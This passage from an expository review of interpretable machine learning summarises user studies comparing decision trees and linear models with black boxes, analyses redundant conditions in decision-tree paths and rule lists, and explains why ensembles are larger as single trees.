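| Large and balanced | 16 | 4 |

Each leaf would have to improve the tree's accuracy, unlike the surplus leaves at the checkpoint. If path length determines speed, people should work out the prediction for a single case about equally fast with the first two trees and more slowly with the third. If the number of leaves determines speed, they should be slow with both large trees. The same people could then list every group that the lender refuses, and reproduce the tree from memory a day later. Those tasks involve the whole model, so the number of leaves is more likely to predict the results.

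Researchers would need to compare rules and weights directly, without involving a network. The loan policy with four warning signs would suit this, because a tree and a linear model can both represent it exactly, so any wrong answer would be the reader's mistake. A second policy, with a score that rises steadily with debt, would favour the weights. Researchers would also need to test trees with well over 16 leaves, perhaps up to 100. Defenders and critics of small models agree that a tree must become unreadable at some size, and these experiments stopped long before reaching it.

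## Experiments comparing simple models with black boxes

To find out whether people understand a simple model better than a black box, researchers have to test people on both. A loan officer who understood the lender's model might predict its answers (simulation), rely on it more (trust), notice when it is wrong (error detection) or make better lending decisions (decision quality). None of these guarantees the others. For example, an officer who copies every answer trusts the model completely but catches none of its errors.

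The results seem to conflict. People did much better with a decision tree than with a small neural network, but no better with readable models than with a random forest. A readable formula also made some mistakes harder to notice.

### Working through a model by hand

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who said they had made a full effort and could do a simple addition. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. The data were invented and had two, three or five features labelled only with letters, so prior knowledge did not help. The data were also simple enough for all three kinds of model to classify the test cases perfectly.

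Readers of the tree followed a flow chart. For the logistic regression they filled in a worksheet, which took them through the weighted sum and told them to put the total t into the formula

1 / (1 + 2.7⁻ᵗ)

The answer was "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. For the network, people filled in the same worksheet for each unit, with one page per layer. After this simulation task, they answered the "what if" question about the same case with one input changed. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

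| Correct answers out of 930 | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

On every measure, people did significantly better with the tree than with logistic regression or the network. On simulation, their results with the other two models did not differ reliably. On "what if" questions about the network, they did no better than chance.

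Guessing would get half of the single answers right, so the percentages for all three models overstate how many participants could work out the answer. If everyone who could not work it out guessed, the share who did work it out is twice the accuracy minus one. For simulation, that gives about 54% for the tree, 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the network. The tree has a large lead, but by this estimate nearly half of the participants failed to follow it.

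The earlier example of a tiny network, with inputs of −85 and −17, shows why the "what if" questions were hard. The follow-up question changed −85 to −89, which raises the first sum from 206.54 to 216.22. In the next layer, all three sums were already negative, so they became zero. The change lowers two of them and doesn't affect the third, so the answer is still "no". A person could work this out without new arithmetic, but only if they understood how the layers fit together.

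Part of the tree's lead may come from the worksheets. The formula with the exponent gives a result above 0.5 exactly when t is above zero, so the last step could have been "answer yes if the total is positive". People using the tree had no arithmetic to do. Slack and colleagues suspect that some people did not understand what the other two tasks required.

### Is it the number of steps or the kind of model?

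Slack and colleagues hoped to compare different kinds of model on one scale by counting the computer's operations. People took longer as the count rose, and with decision trees they also made more mistakes. People's accuracy showed no clear trend within the logistic regressions or within the neural networks.

People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or logistic regression in the study took that many, partly because a tree of that size would have been hard to display. The operation counts for logistic regressions and networks did not overlap. So the experiment cannot show whether people failed because there were too many operations or because the model was a network.

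The networks were tiny by current standards. The paper describes a single hidden layer of three units, although its worksheet shows two such layers before the answer. Even with two layers and five inputs, a network needs only 27 multiplications. The trees, by contrast, had no depth limit, and Slack and colleagues' example tree has a path of ten questions. People apparently coped with fairly large trees because each case uses only one path, which supports the argument for hierarchy more than the argument for few leaves.

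However, nobody runs a real network by hand. Someone who uses a black box sees its inputs and outputs, and may learn from them to predict its output for a new input.

### Identical prices from open and closed formulas

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, but the model used either all eight or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people saw the model's weights (an open model), and others saw only which features it used and what it predicted (a closed model).

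The researchers chose the weights and the apartments so that both models predicted the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came from the presentation. Comparisons between a real tree and a real network lack this control, because their predictions usually differ.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A separate group had no model. The average gaps for the ten ordinary apartments, which typically cost about $1.2 million, were:

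| | Guess of the model's prediction, against the prediction | Own estimate, against the prediction | Own estimate, against the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Open, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Closed, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Closed, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

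People simulated the open two-feature model best, as the researchers had predicted. They simulated the open eight-feature model worse than either closed model, so showing people the weights helped only when there were few of them. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same order.

The poor result for the open eight-feature model in Goldstein and colleagues' study is better evidence for sparsity than the comparison by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between three weights and six. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants had to choose between two answers, which often requires only a rough sense of which answer the weights favor. Working out a price requires calculation, and eight multiplications are hard to do in one's head. However, Goldstein and colleagues looked at this result only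 after seeing the data, so it was not one of their registered hypotheses.

Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow it more closely. In the first experiment, users of the transparent two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it than users of the black-box eight-feature model did in theirs, but their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions. The difference in reported confidence disappeared in the second experiment.

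A third experiment measured reliance with a standard formula called weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the closed eight-feature one.

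Having a model made people's estimates much more accurate on ordinary apartments, but the form of the model made little difference. The largest difference between the four versions was $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price. All four groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's estimates.

### A visible mistake that people missed

The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the price by $700,000. People with the open model could see this weight, and Goldstein and colleagues expected them to notice the problem more often. But in the first two experiments, their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people with the closed model.

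The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so its actual price was known. For this apartment, people with any model did worse than people without one, and people with an open model did worse than people with a closed one.

In the third experiment, the disadvantage of open models disappeared. Goldstein and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. In the earlier experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. When the model's prediction was inflated, an accurate guess of it may have pulled their estimate up. The weights might also have distracted people from the odd facts about the apartment. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, which would have weakened both effects.

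The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, removed the guessing step and gave half of the participants a warning that an apartment was unusual. These were the average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment:

| | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

The model's own prediction was higher than any of these. Participants who saw an open model still did worse when nobody warned them, even though there was no earlier guess to influence them, so distraction is the more likely explanation. Seeing two weights on a screen was apparently enough to distract them. With a warning, the two groups did equally well on this apartment and did not differ significantly on an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

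Because the researchers could read the formula, they noticed that it placed an unreasonable value on bathrooms, and they used this to create some of the odd apartments. The judge in Rudin's example, who sees that a rule list ignores the current charge, is also inspecting a model before relying on it. The participants, however, were pricing one apartment after another and had no reason to examine the formula.

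All four experiments used laypeople and linear models. The black box was a linear formula with its weights hidden, though participants could not have known that it wasn't a deep network. Nobody has shown that seeing the path through a decision tree would distract people in the same way.

### Teachers and property workers with a random forest

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested interpretable models and real black boxes on people with relevant jobs, 168 in schools and 168 in property. The school models predicted whether a Portuguese pupil would fail the final year, and the property models predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear model) and one random forest, with or without SHAP values.

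For each model, participants answered only two questions. They predicted the model's output for one pupil or house, and then, for another, picked the feature that mattered most in the model overall. The interpretable models did not differ significantly from the forests on either question. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

The absence of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models are equally easy to understand. The test depends only on people who got one model right and the other wrong. The published statistics imply that, on the prediction question, only 33 of the 160 people in each field did so, and that they split 20 to 13. That split is compatible with no difference, but also with a gap of about ten percentage points.

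Grouping the models in two also hid differences within each group. According to the paper's appendix, people predicted the housing tree's output significantly better than the output of the linear model or the forest without SHAP. They predicted the output of the forest with SHAP about as well as the tree's. In the school study, no model differed significantly from the tree on this question. So the tree beat a black box without SHAP in one of the two fields, even though interpretable models as a class did not.

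### Mistaking the top question for the most important feature

People who saw the trees did worst on the second question. Bell and colleagues found that they often picked the feature at the top of the tree, or one near the bottom, even though the instructions stated how important each feature was. Of the 76 property workers who saw the tree, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third. Of the 84 who saw the linear model, 71 chose the same feature.

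The first split in a tree need not use the most important feature. Suppose a tree splits first on floor area and then on building quality in every branch. The usual measure of a feature's importance adds up its contributions across all the splits that use it, so building quality might well rank above floor area. A tree diagram shows which feature values lead to which prediction, but it doesn't show these totals. The second question in the experiment was therefore about something the tree was not designed to show.

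The question was also confusing. Participants saw a particular pupil and the model's prediction for that pupil, but had to say which feature was most important across all pupils. Some answered for the pupil they were shown. Bell and colleagues think this made the scores too low.

A more serious problem is that everyone, including people with the plain forest, received a ranking of the features by importance. In the tasks, darker shading marked the more important features in each profile. The shading therefore showed the correct answer to the second question, and participants only had to trust it over the diagram. As with the apartment prices, extra detail seems to have distracted people from something they could have seen.

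The ranking could help with the first question too. A teacher who learns that the first-year grade matters most, and sees that a pupil's grade was very low, can guess that the model predicts failure without knowing how a forest works. Bell and colleagues compare this to using a television without knowing how it produces a picture. The comparison is fair for typical cases, but it is less reassuring when the model predicts failure for a pupil with good grades, because that is when the teacher needs to know how the model reached its answer.

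### Why the studies reached different results

The three studies gave participants different information about the black boxes. Participants in Slack's study had to carry out the network's arithmetic without a general description of what it did. Those in Goldstein's saw examples of a closed model's predictions, and those in Bell's received a summary of what the forest relied on. The three results are compatible if a tree's output is much easier to calculate than a network's, but a good summary is often enough for a rough prediction about a familiar subject.

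A researcher could test that explanation with cases in which common sense and the model disagree. If people with a feature ranking failed on those cases while readers of a small tree succeeded, the earlier success with forests would have come from guessing well about pupils and houses. If both groups did equally well, people would have learned more about the model from the ranking than defenders of small trees expect.

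*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a task on which common sense helps people little. Its models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people get right only about 60% of the time. A logistic regression with a weight for each word was 87.8% accurate, almost the same as the 89.8% for BERT, a deep network for text.

Participants guessed a model's answer and then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in it. During training, but not in the test that followed, some of them saw highlights showing which words had influenced the model. People who had seen the linear model's weights guessed its answers correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had seen no explanation. Both results are barely better than chance. Explanations did not clearly help participants predict BERT's answers either.

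The weights were more useful for editing. In the test, people who had seen them lowered the linear model's confidence by 8.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for people who had not. With BERT, two popular post-hoc methods did not help people do this, but the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT did. A person can therefore learn a few true facts about a model, such as that "my family" makes a review look fake to it, without being able to predict its answers.

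Arora's linear model is open to inspection but large, with a weight for every word in its vocabulary. Defenders of sparsity would not expect people to simulate it, especially from memory.

Newer studies have not repeated these comparisons with larger trees or current networks. The 2026 experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues had no group that used only the black box. Some researchers now save time by using a language model in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanation. When predicting how a classifier will label a hotel review, for instance, it can simply judge the review itself. Bell's teachers could similarly have relied on their own judgment to predict their pupils' grades.

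### Trust and decisions

More recent experiments on trust also give little support to the idea that people rely more on models they can understand. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made each prediction themselves, then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their own. Some also learned which features the system relied on, either in general or for that couple, and some learned the couple's actual decision after each revision.

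Neither kind of explanation reliably raised people's weight of advice. Seeing the outcomes did, but people's predictions improved only modestly. Some people moved beyond the system's estimate, which gives a weight above 1, and others moved away from it, often after its advice had been poor for an earlier couple. Ahn and colleagues added explanations to one system and did not compare it with a simpler one, so their study tests whether interpretability increases trust, as promised, but not the criteria themselves.

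Only one of these studies took place at work. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a fashion company, where staff decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half the decisions, staff received advice based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

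The staff accepted the opaque model's advice more often than the simple model's. When the simple model's weighted average surprised them, they looked for the reason and frequently overruled it. If the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, sales of ten, six and two bags would produce a recommendation of 7.2, and an employee who thought the ten was a fluke would know which number to distrust. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because people believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did. Although the two models performed at similar levels, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

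However, the models also differed in that the staff knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque one, and interviews suggested that this made them more willing to accept it. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the result to the two differences together. The experiment cannot show how much of the effect would have remained if colleagues had vouched for the weighted average too. The effect also appeared only where staff felt very uncertain about demand.

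A doctor who reads a decision tree and rejects its bad advice is using it as Rudin intends, so overruling a model is not in itself a failure of interpretability. Whether overruling improves decisions depends on whether the person has relevant knowledge that the model lacks. At Tapestry, people seem not to have had such knowledge often enough.

### Which of the four benefits the criteria bring

People can predict a model's output more accurately when the model is simple and its workings are visible, but visibility alone is not enough. They predicted the output of a visible two-feature formula more accurately than that of a hidden formula, and they followed trees far more reliably than networks. In the apartment experiments, however, showing people a formula with many features made their predictions worse, so designers may do more harm by showing a long formula than by hiding it.

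None of these experiments found that people trusted readable models more, and the fashion company's staff trusted them less. That would be a drawback for a company that wants employees to follow a good model. It matters less to a court or a hospital, where the aim is for people to rely on a model only when it is right.

Designers with time to inspect a model can find faults in its weights, but people making one decision after another may overlook the same faults unless something prompts them. Goldstein and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. The last suggestion would preserve a small model's advantages for inspection, because people could still read its workings.

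There is no good evidence yet that simple models lead to better decisions than black boxes of equal accuracy. The apartment experiments isolated the effect of the number of features, but no study did the same for if-then rules or partitions. Only Bell and colleagues included an ensemble, and they gave participants a ranking of its features, so we can learn little from their results about how well people can understand a vote among many trees without help.

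## Whether the path through a tree is a good explanation

A path through a decision tree guarantees its prediction, since every case with the same answers reaches the same leaf. But some of those answers may have made no difference to the prediction, so a path that is easy to follow may not show why the model made it. Paths are still usually treated as explanations. *Decision trees*, a 2023 review, describes a tree's explanations as rules of the form "decision D was made because condition C was fulfilled".

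In the loan tree, an applicant whose only fault is unverified income follows a path of four conditions, but the last alone is enough for a refusal. The other three count in the applicant's favour, so it would be strange to list them as reasons for refusing the loan.

### Sufficient reasons

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, compare paths with sufficient reasons, which they call abductive explanations. Let v be a case, vᵢ its value for feature i, and κ(v) the model's prediction for it. A set S of features is sufficient if the following holds for every possible case x:

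if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A set of features S is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Checking this only requires testing the removal of each feature on its own, because an insufficient set stays insufficient when it loses more features.

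Eight of the 16 kinds of loan applicant have unverified income, and the tree refuses all eight, so unverified income is a sufficient set on its own. The empty set is not sufficient, because the tree approves one kind of applicant, so unverified income is also a sufficient reason. The full path is a sufficient set but not a sufficient reason, because it remains sufficient without three of its conditions.

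A path through a tree can leave out some of the sufficient reasons for a decision. Suppose a tree refuses any applicant with a missed payment or unverified income, and checks for missed payments first. For an applicant with both, the path contains only the missed payment. That path is as short as it could be, but an applicant who relied on it might wait for the missed payment to drop off their record, apply again, and be refused for unverified income.

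An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction. Here it consists of both the missed payment and the income. A contrastive explanation always shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason, because the prediction stays the same as long as all the features in any one sufficient reason are unchanged.

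### Why some trees must have long paths

The trouble with the loan tree is not the order of its questions. Suppose a lender has m warning signs and refuses anyone with at least one of them. Izza and colleagues proved that every tree that represents this policy exactly has a path of m conditions where one would be enough. They assume only that the tree stops asking once the outcome is certain. The proof works as follows:

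1. The tree has to start with one of the signs. A yes settles the matter, so that branch ends in a refusal.
2. A no leaves the same policy with m − 1 signs, so the tree has to ask about one of those.
3. This repeats until m − 1 signs have turned out to be absent. The tree must still ask about the last one, because the answer decides between approval and refusal.
4. An applicant who has only that last sign has now answered m questions. Their path has m conditions, but the last one is a sufficient reason by itself.

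With 20 warning signs, the longest path to a refusal has 19 unnecessary conditions. A better training algorithm such as GOSDT could not avoid this, because even the smallest exact tree has such a path.

Other kinds of policy have the same problem. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses one that can be met by either of two pairs of conditions. For example, a lender might approve anyone who has both a steady job and savings, or both a guarantor and collateral. If the tree tests these in order, an applicant with a job, no savings, a guarantor and collateral has a path of four conditions, though the guarantor and collateral are enough for approval. With more pairs, the longest path grows, but the sufficient reason still has only two conditions.

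Some trees have no unnecessary conditions. If a tree refuses a loan application whenever two records of the applicant's employment disagree, both records matter in every case, so each path is a sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues showed that a tree is free of redundancy only if its paths form a rule set with no overlaps and no spare conditions. They expect very few trees in practice to meet that standard.

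### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues checked trees that other researchers had made with GOSDT or its forerunner OSDT and published as examples of optimal sparse trees. They call a path redundant if at least one of its features can be left out of a sufficient reason. The table adds the loan tree and a CART tree for comparison.

| Tree | Leaves | Redundant paths | Share of possible cases on those paths |
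|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 1, OSDT | 7 | 57% | 41% |
| Tic-tac-toe, OSDT | 8 | 75% | 37% |
| COMPAS, OSDT | 5 | 60% | 37% |
| Monk 2, GOSDT | 9 | 55% | 48% |
| Monk 2, CART | 16 | 62% | 22% |
| Loan example | 5 | 60% | 44% |

The four optimal trees have 29 paths in total, and 18 are redundant. On Monk 2, GOSDT's tree is smaller and more accurate than CART's, but its redundant paths cover about twice the share of possible cases that CART's do. Penalising the number of leaves evidently does not remove this kind of redundancy.

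The COMPAS tree shows how a redundant condition can mislead. One of its paths predicts a new arrest for people who have two or three earlier offences, are 25 or younger, and have no juvenile crimes. The last condition is unnecessary, because the tree also predicts an arrest for people of the same age who do have juvenile crimes. The other two conditions are a sufficient reason for the prediction, but someone reading the whole path might conclude that a clean juvenile record counted against these people. Izza and colleagues add that the upper limit of three offences is also unnecessary, since the tree predicts an arrest for anyone with more.

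Four small trees are not much evidence, but Izza and colleagues also trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. In trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial program that they limited to a depth of six, an average of 32.1% of the paths were redundant, and these paths covered 20.1% of the possible cases. For an older program called ITI, the figures were 46.9% and 37.7%. Real cases are not spread evenly over all possible combinations of values, so the share of people affected could be higher or lower. The researchers also list 24 trees from textbooks and surveys, and every one has a redundant path.

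The most extreme figures come from very deep trees. In a tree for thyroid disease with a depth of 48, one path has 40 questions, while its sufficient reasons use only five or six features. Izza and colleagues report more than seven unnecessary features for each necessary one in some such trees. That ratio is probably too high, because it seems to compare questions with features, and a path in ITI's trees often has several questions about the same feature. A tree this deep is also not the kind that advocates of small trees recommend.

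### Removing the unnecessary conditions

A program can shorten any path in a tree to a sufficient reason, and it does not have to try every possible case. The method has three steps:

1. Find every path that leads to a different prediction.
2. For each of those paths, list the features on which it contradicts the path in question.
3. Start with all the features on the path and remove them one at a time. If every list still contains at least one remaining feature, the removal stands. If not, put the feature back.

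It works because a case can reach a different prediction only by following one of the other paths, and it can't follow any of them as long as each conflicts with at least one fixed feature.

The tic-tac-toe tree predicts whether X has won by asking which of five squares X holds. One path has these answers: X is not in the middle, not top left, is bottom right, is not bottom left, and is top right. It leads to a prediction that X has won. Only three paths in the tree lead to the opposite prediction:

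| Path to "X has not won" | Squares that contradict it |
|---|---|
| No X in the middle, top left or bottom right | Bottom right |
| X bottom right, but not in the middle, top left, bottom left or top right | Top right |
| X top left, but not in the middle, bottom left or top right | Top left, top right |

The middle square is in none of the lists, so it can be removed. The top left square can also be removed, because the third list still has the top right. The bottom right must stay, since it is the only entry in the first list. The bottom left can be removed, and the top right must stay. The sufficient reason is that X holds both corners on the right, so three of the path's five features were unnecessary.

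The shorter version also makes a fault in the model easier to see. Holding two corners does not win tic-tac-toe, and O may hold the square between them. The tree is wrong about such boards, which is consistent with its accuracy of 83%. The full path leads to the same mistake, but its three extra conditions make the judgement look more careful than it is.

A faster version of the method removes the features on the path one at a time and walks through the tree after each removal, instead of listing the paths. It takes every branch at questions about removed features, and puts the latest feature back if it reaches a different prediction. The work is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features, so the method runs in polynomial time. The loan tree has nine nodes, counting questions and leaves, and four features, so one path takes at most 36 visits to a node. In the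 tests on public datasets, Interpretable AI took an average of 70 seconds to train a tree, and removing the redundancy from all the tree's paths took 0.06 seconds.

Removing features in a different order can produce a different sufficient reason. Each one stops being sufficient if any of its features is removed, but some may be shorter than others, and finding the shortest is NP-hard.

### Why rule lists are harder to explain

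In a rule list, the obvious explanation is the rule that applied. But every rule after the first has an unstated condition, which is that none of the earlier rules applied. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example with the same structure as this lending policy:

1. If there is a missed payment and high debt, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is verified, approve.
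3. Otherwise, refuse.

Suppose an applicant has a missed payment, high debt and unverified income. The first rule applies, and its two conditions together are a sufficient reason for the refusal. Unverified income is also a sufficient reason, because only the second rule approves loans and it requires verified income. The first rule does not mention income, but to get a loan, this applicant has to verify their income and also fix either the missed payment or the debt.

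A rule can also leave out part of the reason. The second rule approves an applicant with verified income, a missed payment and low debt. Verified income alone does not guarantee approval, because the first rule would have applied if the applicant's debt had been high. The sufficient reason is verified income together with low debt.

Someone can work this out for three rules, but long lists can be much harder. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that no method can find a sufficient reason for every rule list in polynomial time unless P = NP. For example, a list might have many refusal rules, each with several conditions, and approve everyone else. To learn whether it would ever approve anyone, a program has to find feature values that avoid every refusal rule. Any instance of Boolean satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, can be written as such a list by turning each constraint into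 a refusal rule whose conditions describe how to break it. In a tree, however, the path to any approval leaf describes an applicant who would succeed.

Finding a sufficient reason is hard for rule lists, even though every rule list is a one-sided tree, because a question in such a tree can combine several conditions and the quick method for trees is for questions about one feature each. The original loan list has one condition per rule, so the quick method works on it. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that finding a sufficient reason is also hard for rule sets, which are unordered.

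In practice, the difficulty has so far been manageable. Researchers used the CN2 algorithm to train 360 lists on 72 datasets, with between six and 2,055 rules per list. They then used a SAT solver, a program for Boolean satisfiability, to find every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation for every case in the data. Each list took less than half an hour on a laptop. Sufficient reasons averaged between one and 15.8 features, depending on the list, and contrastive explanations averaged at most 2.8.

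They left out algorithms for sparse rule lists, partly because these produced lists with only a couple of rules and a few conditions, too few to be of interest. This omission supports the case for small models, because the proof concerns what happens as lists grow, and the lists Rudin recommends are short enough to check by hand.

### Rule sets whose rules disagree

For some rule sets, a person can read the explanation off the rule that applied. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) worked out when this is possible in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*. If no rule with a different prediction can apply at the same time, the rule's features are sufficient for the prediction. If none of the rule's conditions is redundant either, the features are a sufficient reason. The refusal rules in the loan rule set pass both tests, because each has a single condition and they all have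 the same outcome.

Rules that conflict fail the first test. If one rule rejects anyone with high debt and another approves anyone with verified income, neither explains the result for an applicant who meets both conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, warn that a training method can miss such conflicts if it checks only the cases in the dataset, because two rules that never both applied to a past case may both apply to a new applicant.

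Siala and colleagues searched for conflicts between rules across all possible cases, not just the recorded ones. Rule sets trained with Orange, a common data-mining program, had 175 rules on average, and about 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same case. The figure for Boomer was 99%, which is less surprising because Boomer trains a boosted ensemble of rules that are meant to apply together.

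They also looked for two types of redundant condition in decision trees, treating each path as a rule. A condition is locally redundant if it follows from the other conditions in its rule. For example, "debt above 20% of income" adds nothing to a rule that also requires debt above 40%. A condition is globally redundant if other rules give the same prediction when it fails. In the loan tree, "no missed payment" is globally redundant on every path to a refusal that includes it, since the tree also predicts refusal for people with missed payments. By this definition, six of the tree's 14 conditions (43%) are redundant.

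| Classification trees | scikit-learn | Interpretable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of leaves | 35 | 17 |
| Trees with a globally redundant condition | 175 of 196 | 135 of 177 |
| Average share of such conditions in those trees | 33% | 10% |
| Trees with a locally redundant condition | 123 of 196 | 82 of 177 |
| Average share of such conditions in those trees | 7% | 3% |

The check ran out of time on 21 of the scikit-learn trees. scikit-learn builds trees greedily, while Interpretable AI searches for optimal ones, and Siala and colleagues suggest that optimal trees tend to have less redundancy. But the optimal trees also had half as many leaves, so their size may explain part of the difference. Trees that predict a quantity had almost no global redundancy, because two of their leaves rarely give exactly the same number.

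Post-hoc rules can conflict too. Anchors explains a black box's prediction with a rule intended to be sufficient for it. Siala and colleagues generated anchors for four kinds of model trained on loan data, and between 1.1% and 9.4% of the pairs of anchors with different predictions could apply to the same applicant. The black box gives each applicant only one prediction, so when both rules apply, at least one is wrong. A redundant path in a tree has more conditions than necessary, but it still guarantees its prediction.

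### When to use the path and when the shorter reason

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. But if it means that a person can simulate the model, redundant questions on a path don't make the tree less interpretable. A person working out the prediction for the applicant with unverified income has to answer all four questions anyway, including the three that turn out not to matter.

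A small tree also limits how many unnecessary conditions a path can have. In a tree of depth four, the maximum is three. The loan tree's paths have an average of 1.9 conditions across the 16 kinds of applicant, of which 0.7 are unnecessary. The proof that paths can be arbitrarily longer than sufficient reasons applies only if trees can be arbitrarily deep, which a limit on size prevents.

The critics' own work offers another reply, because it shows that a program can find the shorter reason with little computation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider this an important argument for continuing to use such models. But it changes the case for them, because Rudin argued that a small tree needs no separate explanation, and here a separate program produces one. Her objection to post-hoc explanations does not apply to this one, because a sufficient reason is provably true of the model.

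The path is better than the sufficient reason for checking what the computer did. If a borrower disputes a refusal, an auditor can check the recorded answers in order for errors. A doctor who uses a tree to decide on a treatment also needs the path, because it shows which tests to run and when to stop, whereas the sufficient reason is known only after the results are in.

The shorter reason is better for telling someone why they got a particular result and for checking whether the policy is sensible. The path of the applicant with unverified income describes one of the 16 kinds of applicant, while the sufficient reason covers eight, so a manager learns much more from it about whom the lender refuses. Someone who wants to know what to change needs a contrastive explanation, because both the path and a single sufficient reason may leave out something they would have to change.

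These studies analysed models and did not test readers, so they do not show how often people misread a redundant path. An experiment could give one group the path and another the sufficient reason, then ask both whether the applicant would still have been refused if they had missed a payment. A third group could get the whole tree, which would let them work out the answer from its other branches, but someone who sees only the path cannot tell which of its conditions mattered.

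## Why a vote among simple models is harder to explain than one of them

Suppose a lender checks for 21 warning signs and refuses anyone who has at least 11 of them. This policy is an ensemble of 21 one-question trees, each of which votes to refuse if its sign is present. The ensemble has 42 leaves, while the smallest single tree that makes the same decisions has 705,432.

If any two of three signs are enough for a refusal, the tree has six leaves. It can start with any sign, because all three matter equally. It then checks a second sign and stops if both are present or both are absent. Otherwise, it checks the third. Each result of the first check therefore leads to three leaves.

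With 21 signs, a path cannot end until one side has 11 votes, so every path has between 11 and 21 questions. Changing their order does not help, because the remaining signs always matter equally. For an odd number n of voters, the number of leaves in the smallest tree is

2 × C(n, (n − 1)/2)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n.

| Voters | Leaves in the ensemble | Leaves in the smallest equivalent tree |
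|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 11 | 22 | 924 |
| 21 | 42 | 705,432 |

The size of a model depends on the form it is written in. The policy "refuse anyone with at least 11 of the 21 signs" fits on one line, and a loan officer can apply it by counting. It can be written as a linear model with 21 weights of 1 and a cut-off of 11, but a rule set needs 352,716 rules, one for each possible group of 11 signs. Other policies suit a tree better. Refusing a loan whenever two employment records disagree takes a tree with four leaves, and no linear model can represent it.

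The vote can be summarized in one line only because each tree has a single question and equal weight. A vote among trees with several questions each usually can't be summarized this way, so comparing it with a single tree requires something other than counting parts.

### Measuring interpretability by computation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their predictions. In its example, a journal's software rejects a paper, and the editor might explain the decision to the author in one of three ways. The first is the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The second is a sufficient reason for rejection, such as having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The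 third is a probability, such as the journal accepting only one in 20 papers that never cite the journal.

On this view, one kind of model is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question belongs to an easier class of problems for the first kind. Four levels of difficulty matter here:

- For a problem in P, the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The table below calls such problems "fast".
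- For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample.
- For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution seems to require a long search.
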